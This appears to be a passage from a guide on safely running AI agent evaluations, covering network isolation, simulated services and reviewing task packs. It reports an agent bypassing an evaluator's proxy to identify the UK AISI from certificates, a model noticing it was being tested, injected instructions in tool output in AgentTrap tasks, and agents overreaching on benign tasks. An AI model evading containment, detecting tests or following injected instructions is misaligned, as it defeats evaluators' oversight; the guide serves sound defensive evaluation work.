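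Restricting the network makes a test less realistic, but an open network can also let the agent discover that it is being tested. UK AISI tried to hide its identity from an agent by putting a proxy in front of its internal services. The agent bypassed the proxy, connected directly to external services and identified the institute from those services' security certificates. Blocking direct connections would have contained the agent and kept the institute's identity hidden. The institute says many of its evaluations need services it doesn't control, such as code repositories and third-party tools, so it can't solve the problem by closing every network.

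Simulated services need the same attention to detail. The warning that stopped GPT-5.4 in *CLAWSBENCH* came from the simulation and would be easy to remove. An operator can find such clues by searching the pilot transcripts for the agent's comments on the test, then fix them before the full run.

### Why reading the pack isn't enough

A careful reviewer can catch hostile build scripts and dangerous mounts, but part of an attack may not exist yet when they read the pack. In some *AgentTrap* tasks, a skill's instructions send the agent to a helper program's output, which completes the attack. If the program creates that output during the run, the reviewer can't read it beforehand. Anthropic similarly says that fixing versions and reviewing source code protect against malicious code in outside tools, but not against instructions hidden in the data that a trusted tool later returns. A remote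 service can also change after the operator has approved it.

Reviewing a pack also doesn't show what the agent will do. In the 2026 incidents, most of the agents that overreached were working on tasks written without hostile intent, so the table lists a container and a closed network even for the operator's own tasks.

A review of the pack is still a good reason to drop the outer VM. It is most reliable for the code that runs on the operator's machine, outside the agent's container. It can also find faults that isolation wouldn't fix, such as a target with a real company's name. An operator who skips the review and relies on a strong sandbox may keep their machine safe but still publish meaningless scores.
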